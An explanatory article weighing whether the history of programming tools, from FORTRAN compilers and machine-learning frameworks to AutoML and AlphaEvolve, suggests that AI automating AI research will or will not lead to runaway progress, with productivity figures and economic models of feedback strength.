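# Earlier programming tools as a guide to AI that automates AI research

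## What is the argument from earlier programming tools?

Since the 1950s, programmers have written programs that help them write other programs. These tools have taken over one part of the job after another, and in the mid-2020s AI systems began to take over much of what remained. Companies that develop AI now use those systems to build the next ones. Some researchers think this could lead to runaway progress, with each system helping to build a better one sooner. Others doubt it, partly because programmers have used tools to build better tools for decades without causing runaway progress.

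The oldest of these tools is the compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions a machine can run. Compilers made it practical to use high-level languages, in which one statement stands for many machine instructions. A shared library is a collection of ready-made code that many programs can use, so programmers don't have to rewrite the arithmetic of a neural network each time. AutoML is software that automates choices in building a machine-learning model, such as its settings or architecture. Code completion suggests the next piece of code as a person types. A coding agent, the newest of these tools, is an AI system that receives a goal and then writes, runs and corrects code over many steps. Examples include Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and OpenAI's Codex.

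Writing code is only one part of AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing the next idea. The experiments also need a lot of computing power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that in 2024 only about 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went into final training runs, and about 90% into experiments. A compiler helps with the code, but not with coming up with ideas, judging whether a result is worth believing or getting more chips.

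### The premises and who disputes them

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Earlier tools automated large parts of programming.
2. Programmers used some of those tools to build the tools' own successors.
3. Progress did not run away.
4. Coding agents are another tool of this kind.
5. So coding agents will make people more productive, as the earlier tools did, and progress will not run away this time either.

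Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a version of this argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described compilers as "early software automation" and listed Google Search, code editors, autocomplete and Claude Code together as "part of the same speed-up". He had once looked at economic growth figures for the effects of computers and mobile phones and found no visible effect from either. He expects the same for AI because new technology spreads slowly. Dash (2026), in *Coding agents as the new compilers*, makes the comparison from a programmer's perspective, saying that each generation of tools has hidden the layer beneath it, until only a small percentage of programmers still worked on that layer.

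Hardly anyone disputes premises 1 and 2. Compilers routinely compile their own next versions.

Karpathy himself would word premise 3, that progress did not run away, differently. He told Patel that "we've been recursively self-improving and exploding for a long time", but so smoothly that growth stays on the same curve. Patel replied that there is a precedent for a change of regime, since growth rose from around 0.2% a year to around 2% with the Industrial Revolution. He added that an observer in 1770 or 1870 could not have pointed to one key invention behind the change. Karpathy was suspicious of the records from before the Industrial Revolution, though he held no strong opinion on them.

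Most of the disagreement concerns premise 4, that coding agents belong with the earlier tools. Patel objected that a true replacement for a human worker differs in kind from anything that makes workers more productive, "because it's labor itself". He compared it to 10 billion extra people arriving on the planet. Karpathy replied that computers took over human labour long ago and the pattern held. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives another reason to treat AI as different. People reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computers, but they could never use those gains to get bigger brains or faster neurons, as an AI could do with its equivalents.

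Patel said that he did not mean the coding systems of 2025. In February 2026 Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed a compiler that a group of Claude agents had written. According to Willison (2026), Lattner saw AI coding as the automation of implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. That description arguably also fits a compiler in large part. So a person can consistently accept premise 4 for the agents of early 2026 and reject it for a later system that needs nobody to choose its problems. It remains unclear how much those two kinds of system differ.

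Rejecting premise 4 also doesn't show that the conclusion of the argument from earlier tools is false. Cunningham and colleagues show that even if AI agents are labour and can do all of AI research, runaway progress may not follow, because discoveries may get harder to make or some other necessary input may run short.

### Three outcomes that people confuse

Both sides use words like "acceleration" for quite different things, and an invented example helps to distinguish them. In the example, a research team with a fixed number of people and chips works on algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of AI performance. If the same performance takes half the computing power, efficiency has doubled. The team makes the easy discoveries first, so each doubling takes 25% more work than the one before. The table shows how many months each doubling takes.

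| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new tools | 12 | 15 | 18.8 | 23.4 | 29.3 |
| One-time gain in speed | 12 | 15 | 9.4 | 11.7 | 14.6 |
| Steady gain that offsets harder problems | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 12 | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |

With a one-time gain, a tool that doubles the team's speed arrives before the third doubling and never improves. Every later doubling takes half the time it otherwise would, but the slowdown resumes at once, and by the fifth doubling the team is slower than when it began.

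With the steady gain, the tools get 25% better at every doubling, which exactly cancels the growing difficulty. Better AI makes better tools, which in turn make better AI, but even with this feedback the pace does not rise. Karpathy's "exploding", which leaves growth at 2% a year, is closest to this case.

Self-sustaining acceleration, informally called "runaway progress", is AI progress that keeps getting faster without growth in outside inputs such as people or chips. It happens in the table because the tools improve by two thirds at every doubling, much more than the difficulty increases. Each doubling then takes three quarters as long as the last, and an endless series of doublings would fit into 48 months. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for this limiting case, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. They do not expect the conditions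 for acceleration to hold forever. One part of the work may hit a ceiling, or a part that AI cannot improve may come to dominate. The acceleration would then be a temporary "growth spurt".

The three cases correspond to a condition in their paper. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input. Cunningham and colleagues ask by what percentage the rate of discovery rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by one percent, with the outside inputs held constant. That number is the feedback strength, and it has two parts:

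*feedback strength = direct effect of past discoveries on new ones + (effect of AI capability on discovery × effect of efficiency on AI capability)*

Growth slows down if the total is below 1, stays constant at exactly 1, and speeds up by itself above 1. The growing difficulty in the table amounts to a direct effect of about 0.68, so the loop through AI has to contribute 0.32 to keep growth constant. In the accelerating case, it contributes 0.74. A one-time gain multiplies the rate of discovery once but adds nothing to either part of the total, so even a very large gain can fail to set off an acceleration.

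This is also why a single measurement of uplift is weak evidence for any one of these cases. Uplift is how many times more work a person or team completes with a tool than without it. In the example, the one-time tool gives an uplift of 2, the steadily improving tools reach 1.95 by the fourth doubling, and the accelerating ones pass 2 between the second and the third. A survey in which engineers report working twice as fast would be consistent with all three. Telling them apart requires knowing whether uplift keeps growing as AI improves, and whether it grows faster than the problems get harder.

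The term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) adds to the confusion. It generally means AI improving the process that makes better AI, but authors differ on how much automation it requires. Anthropic reserves it for a system that could design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". Willison (2026) defines it as AI systems helping to train their successors, which the coding agents of 2026 already do. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some definitions require only that a technology contribute to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology in history. Compilers meet that definition, and Karpathy's remark about a long-running explosion relies on it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a description in between in October 2025, quoted in Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI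 Superintelligence?*: "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Two people can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. Establishing that it has begun, in any of these senses, does not establish whether the feedback strength is above 1.

### Why the choice of comparison matters

The inference depends on a reference class, a set of past cases used to predict a new case judged to be similar. If the class is programming tools, the prediction is that coding agents will have effects similar to those of earlier tools. Patel prefers a different class, places that suddenly had many capable people ready to work, and cites Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which grew by more than 10% a year for decades. A third possible class is the few known changes in the long-run growth rate, of which the Industrial Revolution is the best documented.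 An AI system that does research resembles cases in all three classes in some respect. Forecasters cannot determine which resemblance matters by counting cases, and each side tends to pick the class that fits what it already believes about AI.

Yudkowsky responds by looking for the underlying mechanism instead of arguing from supposedly similar events. His paper recounts the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago on 2 December 1942. Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite in six-inch steps. After each step the neutron level rose and then settled. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. The average number of new neutrons produced by each neutron had risen past 1, but only to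 1.0006. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier steps would have predicted another plateau, but Fermi predicted the climb correctly because he understood what determined that average.

Yudkowsky says he intends no analogy between uranium and intelligence, and the story is not evidence that AI is near a threshold. It does show the weak point of the inference, which is that past plateaus bear on the next case only if whatever kept feedback too weak in those cases is still there. Fermi could calculate his number, but nobody can yet do that for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues write that they have "almost no evidence" on how strongly research effort responds to better AI, which is one of the quantities their condition depends on. Until that changes, the record of earlier tools is a reasonable starting point for a forecast but does not justify certainty.

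### The dispute since 1965

Both sides can start from the work of I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1962) described the tool effect when he observed that better programming techniques, even more than better computers, were greatly speeding up work on programs that play draughts and prove theorems, because programmers could now build with larger and more intuitive units than elementary instructions. Three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine that far surpassed people in every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Yudkowsky noted in 2013 that many people had since questioned the "unquestionably".

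In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *The New Yorker* in 2021 that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more one examines its assumptions, as Olsen reports in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) restated the case in favour as a loop in which AI designs better software, and that software makes AI more capable of designing the next improvement. By September 2026 the debate had moved on to measuring this feedback. Cunningham and colleagues estimated, very roughly, that it was still too weak to sustain acceleration on its own but appeared to be getting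 stronger.

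## How much did compilers and high-level languages raise programmers' productivity?

FORTRAN, the first widely used high-level language, came out in 1957. Its developers estimated that it cut the time needed to code a problem by a factor of 4 to 20. An experiment published in 2000 found that newer languages such as Python roughly halved the time again on one small task. Compilers also produced faster programs over time, but the gain was probably only a few percent a year. All of these figures are rough, and the largest is the FORTRAN developers' estimate of their own tool.

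### What the compiler took over

John Backus, who led the IBM group that created FORTRAN, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that before 1954 programmers wrote almost everything in machine language or assembly language. Machine language consists of the numeric codes that a processor carries out directly. Assembly language replaces the numbers with short names, but the programmer still writes about one line per machine instruction. Programmers also had to choose a place in memory for every number and work out the order of the arithmetic. Many early computers had no built-in instructions for floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point) or for stepping through a table, so programmers had to build these operations from simpler ones.

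The first example in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, by Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957), computes one root of the quadratic equation Ax² + Bx + C = 0. In FORTRAN it takes a single statement:

```
ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A
```

Two asterisks raise a number to a power, and SQRTF takes a square root. A machine that does its arithmetic in one working register needs about a dozen steps for the same calculation. The table shows simplified versions of the instructions of the IBM 704, the computer for which the group wrote FORTRAN. T1 and T2 are memory cells for intermediate results.

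| Step | Instruction | Register now holds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load A | A |
| 2 | Multiply by C | AC |
| 3 | Store in T1 | AC |
| 4 | Load B | B |
| 5 | Divide by 2 | B/2 |
| 6 | Store in T2 | B/2 |
| 7 | Multiply by T2 | (B/2)² |
| 8 | Subtract T1 | (B/2)² − AC |
| 9 | Run the square-root routine | √((B/2)² − AC) |
| 10 | Subtract T2 | √((B/2)² − AC) − B/2 |
| 11 | Divide by A | the root |
| 12 | Store in ROOT | the root |

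The compiler computed B/2 only once, and it squared the result with a multiplication instead of a slower general routine for powers.

Translating formulas was easier for the compiler than producing efficient code to work through a table of numbers. The obvious way to find each entry in memory involves a multiplication, but a good hand coder would just add a fixed amount to the previous address. The compiler had to analyze the structure of the whole program to establish when this shortcut was safe. The 704 also had only three index registers, the fast counters that programs use for such work, so the compiler first produced a program for an imaginary 704 with an unlimited number of them. It then simulated the flow of that program, using random numbers to choose branches, to estimate which parts would run most often. Finally, it assigned the three real registers to minimize the time lost in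 those parts.

### What the developers claimed

Grace Hopper, who helped program the early commercial computer UNIVAC, had already proposed automating part of this work. Her paper *The Education of a Computer* (Hopper, 1952) described a "compiling routine" that would fetch ready-made pieces of code from a catalogue and join them into a program. The programmer still had to break a formula into operations the catalogue contained. To compute e^(−x²) sin cx, for example, the programmer would list five operations: square x, take the exponential, multiply c by x, take the sine, and multiply the two results. FORTRAN later automated this step too.

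Hopper expected that, with a well-stocked library, programming would take "hours, rather than weeks", and that the programmer could go back to being a mathematician. Her paper contains no timings to support this forecast.

Backus had an economic reason for proposing FORTRAN. At a typical computer centre, the programmers cost at least as much as the machine, and debugging took up between a quarter and half of the machine's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three quarters of the cost of running a computer, and this share would grow as computers got cheaper. His group aimed to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been.

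Backus and colleagues describe a programmer who took a one-day course and then wrote a program of 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The 704 compiled it into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first run gave wrong results, but he found the faulty statement by studying the output, and the program worked after he rewrote it. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging, and that the hand-coded version would not have run appreciably faster.

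If three days means 24 working hours, FORTRAN made the coding about six times faster. Including the day of training, this first job went about twice as fast. Backus and colleagues warn that a single case is seldom a good measure, especially when the people who built the system choose it.

They also give ranges for the first problems that people programmed in FORTRAN, which included reactor shielding, weather prediction and helicopter design. Each statement produced about 4 to 20 machine instructions. Coding was also about 4 to 20 times faster than in assembly language, though they found this "difficult to estimate accurately". The biggest savings came on problems with complicated loops and tables, where the compiler did the planning and bookkeeping.

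The saving on a whole project was smaller. Preparing a problem accounted for about two thirds of the cost of solving it on a large computer. Even if FORTRAN had cut the whole preparation cost to a fifth, the total cost would have fallen by only a little more than half.

The FORTRAN group had hoped for larger gains. In its preliminary report of 1954, it predicted that FORTRAN "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", which Backus later called hopelessly optimistic. Because of this optimism, the first version had weak facilities for catching errors. The group was also telling customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months, but it took more than two years.

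### Who resisted, and how quickly they gave way

Programmers in 1954 doubted that any of this could work, and Backus thinks later readers will struggle to grasp how strong their scepticism was. It was partly justified, because the "automatic programming" systems they knew slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten. Enthusiasts had advertised some of these systems as having almost human abilities to understand the user, but they turned out to be clumsy. Experienced programmers concluded that nobody could automate the writing of efficient code. When Backus and two colleagues toured IBM's customers in late 1954 and early 1955, the audiences mostly disbelieved the claim about efficient programs and offered almost no suggestions.

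The 704 made the problem harder. Earlier systems could be inefficient because most of the running time went into slow floating-point routines. The 704 did floating-point arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster, which made other inefficiencies noticeable. The group believed that programs running at half the speed of hand-written ones would seriously endanger FORTRAN's acceptance. Much of the compiler's complexity comes from the effort to avoid this.

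Programmers also had less technical motives. According to Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, assembly programmers disliked giving up control over the machine and feared for the standing of their hard-won skill. Some of Hopper's colleagues thought automatic programming would make programmers obsolete. In a 1965 briefing for managers, also cited by Haldar, the computer maker Honeywell conceded that a highly skilled assembly programmer could still beat the output of a compiler for COBOL, a high-level language for business, but asked how many such people the average computer centre had, or needed.

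Resistance did not last long once the compiler worked. An April 1958 survey of 26 computer centres with a 704 found that more than half used FORTRAN for most of their problems. By that autumn FORTRAN was producing more than half the machine instructions for the roughly 66 machines of this type. Backus reports this figure only for the 704, though Haldar applies it to IBM computers in general. Adoption this fast suggests that users found the gain large enough to justify the compiling time, but it doesn't show how large the gain was.

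### Measured comparisons between languages

Actual measurements have to come from a much later step up, from conventional high-level languages to scripting languages. *An Empirical Comparison of Seven Programming Languages* (Prechelt, 2000) collected 80 programs that all turn telephone numbers into words, using a fixed code from letters to digits and a dictionary of 73,113 words. The programs came from 74 programmers, according to Prechelt's technical report on the same data, *An empirical comparison of C, C++, Java, Perl, Python, Rexx, and Tcl* (2000). C, C++ and Java are conventional high-level languages, in which the programmer declares what type of data each variable holds. Perl, Python, Rexx and Tcl are scripting languages, which usually don't require such declarations.

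The median time to design, write and test the program was 3.1 hours in the scripting languages and 10.0 hours in the conventional ones. The conventional programs were typically two to three times as long, but they ran faster on some parts of the task and generally used less memory, at least in C and C++.

The two groups differed in more than language. Master's students in computer science wrote the C, C++ and Java programs during an earlier controlled experiment, in which the experimenter measured their time. Volunteers recruited through internet newsgroups wrote the scripts and reported their own hours. One admitted reading the task two weeks before starting, "during which my subconscious may have already worked on the solution". The volunteers also had test data that the students lacked. Prechelt allows for these differences by claiming an advantage of only about a factor of two, although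 the medians differ by a factor of three.

Part of the gain came from the features each language made easy to use. Most of the scripting programmers stored the dictionary in an associative array, a built-in structure that looks up an entry by its key, and used it for most of the searching. Almost all the others wrote their own search code, many of them using a tree with ten branches at each node. Java and C++ had equivalents of the associative array in their libraries, but nobody in the experiment used them, so the comparison partly measures programmers' habits.

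On average, the differences between programmers using the same language were at least as large as the differences between languages. Prechelt warns against applying the results to other kinds of problem, and he doubts that scripting languages would do as well on them.

A factor of two is much less than the 4 to 20 of the FORTRAN paper. The two studies used different methods on different tasks, so the ratio between them means little, but a smaller gain from later languages fits an argument by the software engineer Fred Brooks in his essay "No Silver Bullet". *Let's talk about LLMs*, a blog essay about AI coding, quotes him as saying that "the biggest payoff from such languages came from the first transition", since each later language has fewer unnecessary difficulties to remove. Backus considered the conventional languages of the late 1970s "very weak programming aids". He thought that far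 more powerful ones would already be in use if anyone had found a way to run them efficiently, which leaves open the possibility of another large step.

### Why lines of code mislead

Counting the lines each programmer writes in a year is a flawed way to track productivity over decades, as the 1957 job shows. The table uses the programmer's own estimate for hand coding and again treats three days as 24 hours.

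| | By hand | In FORTRAN |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of coding | 24 | 4 |
| Lines written | about 1,000 | 47 |
| Lines written per hour | 42 | 12 |
| Machine instructions produced per hour | 42 | 250 |
| Working programs | 1 | 1 |

FORTRAN made this programmer six times as productive in machine instructions but less than a third as productive in lines written. The sixfold figure is more accurate here, but only because the compiled program was about as compact as a hand-written one. A worse compiler that produced 2,000 instructions for the same job would have doubled his apparent output.

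According to an old rule of thumb, programmers write about the same number of lines per hour in any language. Barry Boehm's Cocomo and Capers Jones's language tables, both widely used to estimate the effort a software project will need, assume this. The ranges in the FORTRAN paper roughly agree with the rule, since programs got shorter by a factor of 4 to 20 and coding got faster by the same factor. In Prechelt's data, the differences in lines per hour between languages were small and mostly within the range of chance, although Java programmers were somewhat slower. But he used the rule to check whether the volunteers had reported their hours honestly, so their half of the data isn't independent evidence for it.

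If the rule holds, a chart of lines per person per year would stay flat as programmers moved from assembly language to FORTRAN and on to Python. The whole gain would come from each line doing more, which a count of lines doesn't measure. Counting lines also makes roundabout work look more productive. In Prechelt's experiment, a programmer who built a search tree by hand wrote more lines than one who used the built-in array, though both programs served the same purpose of looking up telephone numbers.

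Comparisons between projects are even worse, because the difficulty of the work varies so much. The FORTRAN compiler contained about 24,000 instructions and took 18 person-years, or roughly 1,300 instructions per person per year. The programmer in the FORTRAN test produced 1,000 instructions in an afternoon. A better tool explains some of this difference, but the compiler team also had to design the language and invent most of their methods as they worked, while he had what they called "a rather simple but sizable job".

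### How much faster compilers made the programs themselves

Compilers can also raise productivity in another sense, by producing programs that run faster on the same computer. Researchers have worked on such optimising compilers since FORTRAN. In 1998, as Scott reports in *On Proebsting's Law*, the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting observed that this work doubles the speed of typical programs only every 18 years, a gain of about 4% a year. Computational Complexity's *Moore's Law of Code Optimization* (2015) compares this with the popular version of Moore's law, in which better hardware doubles the speed of computers every 18 months. At that rate, hardware makes programs about 4,000 times as fast in the 18 years that compiler research takes to double their speed. Proebsting suggested that research on programming languages might do better to concentrate on programmers' productivity.

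*On Proebsting's Law* (2022), a blog post with the same title as Scott's report, describes an informal re-test. The author compiled the same 8,500-line library for processing 3D models with two versions of Lattner's compiler framework LLVM, from April 2010 and August 2020, and timed the results on the same machine. Under Proebsting's law, the newer version should have made the code about 50% faster. Most of the routines ran 10–20% faster, and a couple ran up to 5% slower. Compiling with optimisation took more than twice as long with the newer version. The author half-jokingly proposes a revised law in which compiler improvements double the speed of code every 50 years.

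This was an evening's work on one library whose code people had already tuned carefully by hand, which leaves a compiler less to improve. A language whose first compiler was slow would presumably show a larger gain. Computational Complexity adds that some optimisations eventually move into the hardware, which makes the compilers' record look worse than it should.

The early success of FORTRAN may explain part of the slow progress. Its developers aimed to match the speed of hand-written code and largely succeeded, so later compilers started close to the level of a good human programmer. Backus claims that no other compiler handled loops and tables as well as FORTRAN's until the middle or late 1960s. The original FORTRAN IV compiler produced slower programs than the FORTRAN II compiler. Since compilers compile themselves, a better compiler can also make its successor run faster, but a gain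 of 10–20% in ten years limits that speedup to about the same amount.

### More programmers and larger programs

The number of programmers grew as programming became easier. In 1958, IBM's customers ran about 66 IBM 704 computers at about 60 sites. According to an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, tens of millions of people now write web and mobile applications and the systems behind them. The essay attributes this growth to elastic demand. As software became easier to make, its price fell, and people wanted so much more of it that the total amount of programming work increased.

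The languages also made programming possible for people who could not have done it before. The FORTRAN group taught non-programmers in courses of one to three days, and scientists began to write their own programs. Haldar says that companies could train ordinary employees to write useful COBOL in a few months.

Neither O'Reilly nor Haldar gives yearly counts of programmers, and computers became enormously cheaper over the same decades, so it is unclear how much of the growth in the number of programmers came from high-level languages and how much from cheaper hardware. Languages made programmers easier to train and software cheaper to write, but cheap hardware would have raised the demand for programmers even if everyone had kept using assembly language.

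Programs grew as well. The first FORTRAN programs ranged from about 10 statements to well over 1,000, or from about 100 to 7,500 machine instructions. The library in the LLVM test has 8,500 lines of C++, compiles in about a second and is only one component for other programs to use. Some of the extra effort went into quality. O'Reilly's essay compares this with animated film, where rendering one frame of a recent superhero movie may take as long as rendering all of Pixar's first feature did, even though computers are now far faster.

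The software industry gained a great many people and machines after 1957, which makes it harder to tell from its history whether programming tools helped programmers build better ones. The total amount of software could have risen rapidly without this feedback, and the industry could have become very large even if output per programmer rose slowly.

### What "automatic programming" meant

Brooks's essay also quotes David Parnas, another software engineer, who wrote that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was presently available".

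The history supports him. Backus writes that in 1954 many programmers used the term for a system that let them write short names for instructions and memory addresses, which is now called assembly language. Others used it for a system that fetched routines from a library. Three years later the FORTRAN group presented its compiler as an "automatic coding system". To someone used to writing the twelve steps in the table above, the statement that begins with ROOT looked like a description of the problem, from which the machine wrote the program. Programmers today would call that statement the program. By the time of "No Silver Bullet", automatic programming had come to mean generating a program from a specification of the problem.

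In each case the machine took over writing the lower-level instructions that programmers had been writing, and programmers could state what they wanted in a shorter form. They still had to state it exactly. When the FORTRAN programmer got the wrong output, the mistake was in one of his own 47 statements, which the compiler had translated accurately.

*Let's talk about LLMs* applies Parnas's remark to language models that write code, and treats automatic programming as the closest match in Brooks's essay to what companies now offer programmers. On this view, plain English is the next higher-level language. That seems a fair description of a system that turns a person's request into code, but Parnas was talking about tools for people who already knew what program they wanted. Hopper's aim in her paper was broader, "to replace, as far as possible, the human brain by an electronic digital computer".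 In 1952 this mostly meant automating arithmetic and the drudgery of coding, and the mathematician still supplied the problem.

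## Did shared libraries and AutoML speed up machine-learning research?

Shared libraries automated one of the most tedious parts of building a neural network. They almost certainly sped up research, but there seem to be no good measurements of how much. Researchers have tested AutoML more carefully, and found that several well-known search methods were little better than picking designs at random from the same set of options. AlphaEvolve, a newer search system from Google DeepMind, has saved Google about 1% of the computing used for some very large jobs. Over the same years, the computing power a language model needs to reach a given performance has halved about every eight months. The only visible change in that trend came in 2017, and a new network design explains it better than any tool does.

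### What the frameworks took over

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program runs the network on an example and computes the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. It then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss.

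Researchers used to derive the gradient formulas by hand and then program them. They had to do both again whenever they changed the network's design. Mistakes were hard to find because the program would often still run, but the network would learn badly. Graphics processors (GPUs) are much faster at this kind of arithmetic, but using them required further specialised code.

With automatic differentiation, researchers don't have to derive gradients by hand. The software records every elementary step of the calculation and then works backwards from the loss, using the known derivative of each step. The table shows this for a tiny network with two weights, u and v. The network's input is 3, its output is v × u × 3, and the correct answer is 1.

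| Quantity | Value | Effect of a small change on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Weight u | 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Weight v | 0.5 | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| h = u × 3 | 6 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 |
| Output p = v × h | 3 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Error e = p − 1 | 2 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Loss = e² | 4 | 1 |

The software fills in the values from top to bottom and the effects from bottom to top. Raising v by 0.01 would raise the loss by about 0.24, so training lowers v.

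The backward pass also saves a great deal of computing. Changing each weight in turn and rerunning the network would take a million extra runs for a million weights, but the backward pass finds all million effects with only as much computing as a few runs. Mathematicians knew the method by the 1970s, and neural-network researchers had used it since the 1980s under the name backpropagation. With the new frameworks, a researcher writes only the forward calculation, and the software produces the backward pass automatically.

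From around 2010, researchers could describe a network in Python using Theano, a library from the University of Montreal. Theano worked out the gradient and generated code for the GPU, so it was a compiler for a specialised language. Google's TensorFlow, released in November 2015, worked in a similar way. PyTorch, which Facebook released in early 2017, didn't need a separate description of the network. It recorded the steps while an ordinary Python program ran, so researchers could use normal loops and look at intermediate values when something went wrong.

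Researchers using a framework still chose the network, the data and the loss, and had to judge whether a good result was real. The division of labour was much the same with FORTRAN, but there doesn't seem to be a figure for frameworks comparable to the FORTRAN developers' factor of 4 to 20. The gain must have varied a lot, because without a framework, someone training a standard network could copy working code, while someone trying an unusual design would have had to derive everything again.

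### What it would cost to rebuild open-source software

*The Value of Open Source Software* (Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou, 2024) estimates what companies would have to spend if free, openly shared code did not exist. Most of this code is unrelated to machine learning, but Theano, TensorFlow and PyTorch are all open source.

According to the technology news site The Stack, the researchers used a census of libraries inside commercial software and scans of nearly nine million websites to find which packages companies use. They counted the lines of code in each package and used COCOMO II, a later version of Barry Boehm's Cocomo, to convert the counts into hours of work. They consider their totals too low because they left out operating systems.

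Rewriting all the packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to rewrite every package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much. Companies spent an estimated $3.4 trillion on software in 2020. Adding the $8.8 trillion gives the study's best-known result, that companies would spend about 3.5 times as much without open source.

The software developer Whitacre (2024) rejects that result in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*. He argues that if free packages disappeared, some company would write each one and sell it to the others. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou also calculate this case in an appendix and get only $177 million, which would increase companies' spending by 0.005%.

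Whitacre is right that thousands of companies would not each write their own copy of the same library. But $177 million is only about 4% of the study's estimated cost of writing the packages once, so it looks too low as a measure of their value. Changing one assumption can move the estimate of that value by a factor of almost 50,000, so the estimate is very imprecise.

Neither figure measures the speed of research. A rebuilding cost counts the hours people would spend doing the same work without the library. But without PyTorch, most researchers would have used something clumsier and tried fewer ideas rather than write their own version. Ann Schlemmer, who heads a company that supports open-source databases, told The Stack that time spent building basic software is time taken away from services that customers want. In research, the equivalent loss is the experiments that nobody would have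 run, and counting lines of code can't measure that.

### How AutoML searches for a model

Frameworks made it quicker to try a design, and AutoML then automated the choice of which design to try. An AutoML system has a search space (the set of models it can choose from), a search method that proposes candidates from that set, and a score that ranks the candidates, usually by their accuracy on data held back from training.

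The simplest search covers only a few settings. With five possible step sizes for updating the weights and four possible network sizes, a program can train all 20 combinations and keep the best. Searching for a whole network design is much harder because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google made the best-known early attempt, in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They wanted a network that sorts small images from the standard CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. Each layer slides a set of filters over the image to detect patterns. For each layer, the search could choose among four filter heights, four widths and four numbers of filters, which makes 64 combinations per layer and about 69 billion for six layers.

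A neural network called the controller proposed designs for other networks. The system trained each proposed network, measured its accuracy, and adjusted the controller to make designs like the accurate ones more likely. It used 800 GPUs at once and trained 12,800 networks. The final design had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a comparable network that people had designed.

Human choices contributed to this narrow win. Zoph and Le chose the options for each layer and the two places where the network would shrink the image. After the search, they added 40 filters to every layer, which cut the error rate from 4.47% to 3.65%. Without the added filters, the network would have had a higher error rate than the human design.

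The computation needed for a search soon fell more than a thousandfold. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, by Pham and colleagues (2018), introduced a method called ENAS that needed less than 16 hours on a single GPU. Zoph and Le's system had trained every candidate from scratch. ENAS trains one large network that contains all the candidates as parts, so a new candidate can reuse weights learned by earlier ones. This improvement to the tool came from researchers rather than from an earlier search.

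### How the searches compare with random choice

Even a poor search method can find a good design if the search space contains enough of them. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, tested for this by replacing the search method with random choice. They used CIFAR-10 and the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text used to test language models.

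Random choice did at least as well as ENAS on both benchmarks, as long as the program stopped training weak candidates early. It did better still when Li and Talwalkar combined it with weight sharing, achieving the best result of any architecture search on the Penn Treebank at the time. This suggests that the saving in ENAS came mostly from sharing weights and that its trained controller added little. Li and Talwalkar also examined why published results in the field were hard to reproduce.

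Yang, Esperança and Carlucci reached a similar conclusion in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard* (2020). They tested eight search methods on five image datasets and compared each method with the average accuracy of randomly chosen designs from its own search space. Many of the methods barely beat this average. The details of how the final network was trained affected its accuracy more than the design the search had found.

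People had therefore done much of the work before the search began, by building the search space from kinds of layer that they knew from years of experience worked on images. The searches could still be useful, since a slightly better network may be worth a few hours of GPU time. But they automated less of the research than one would guess from seeing a machine-designed network beat a human-designed one.

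### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches a much larger space because it uses language models to rewrite program code. Programs that improve programs are an old idea, and EURISKO, from around 1980, revised its own rules of thumb. But a language model can propose sensible changes to almost any code. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended the system for problems where "progress can be clearly and systematically measured".

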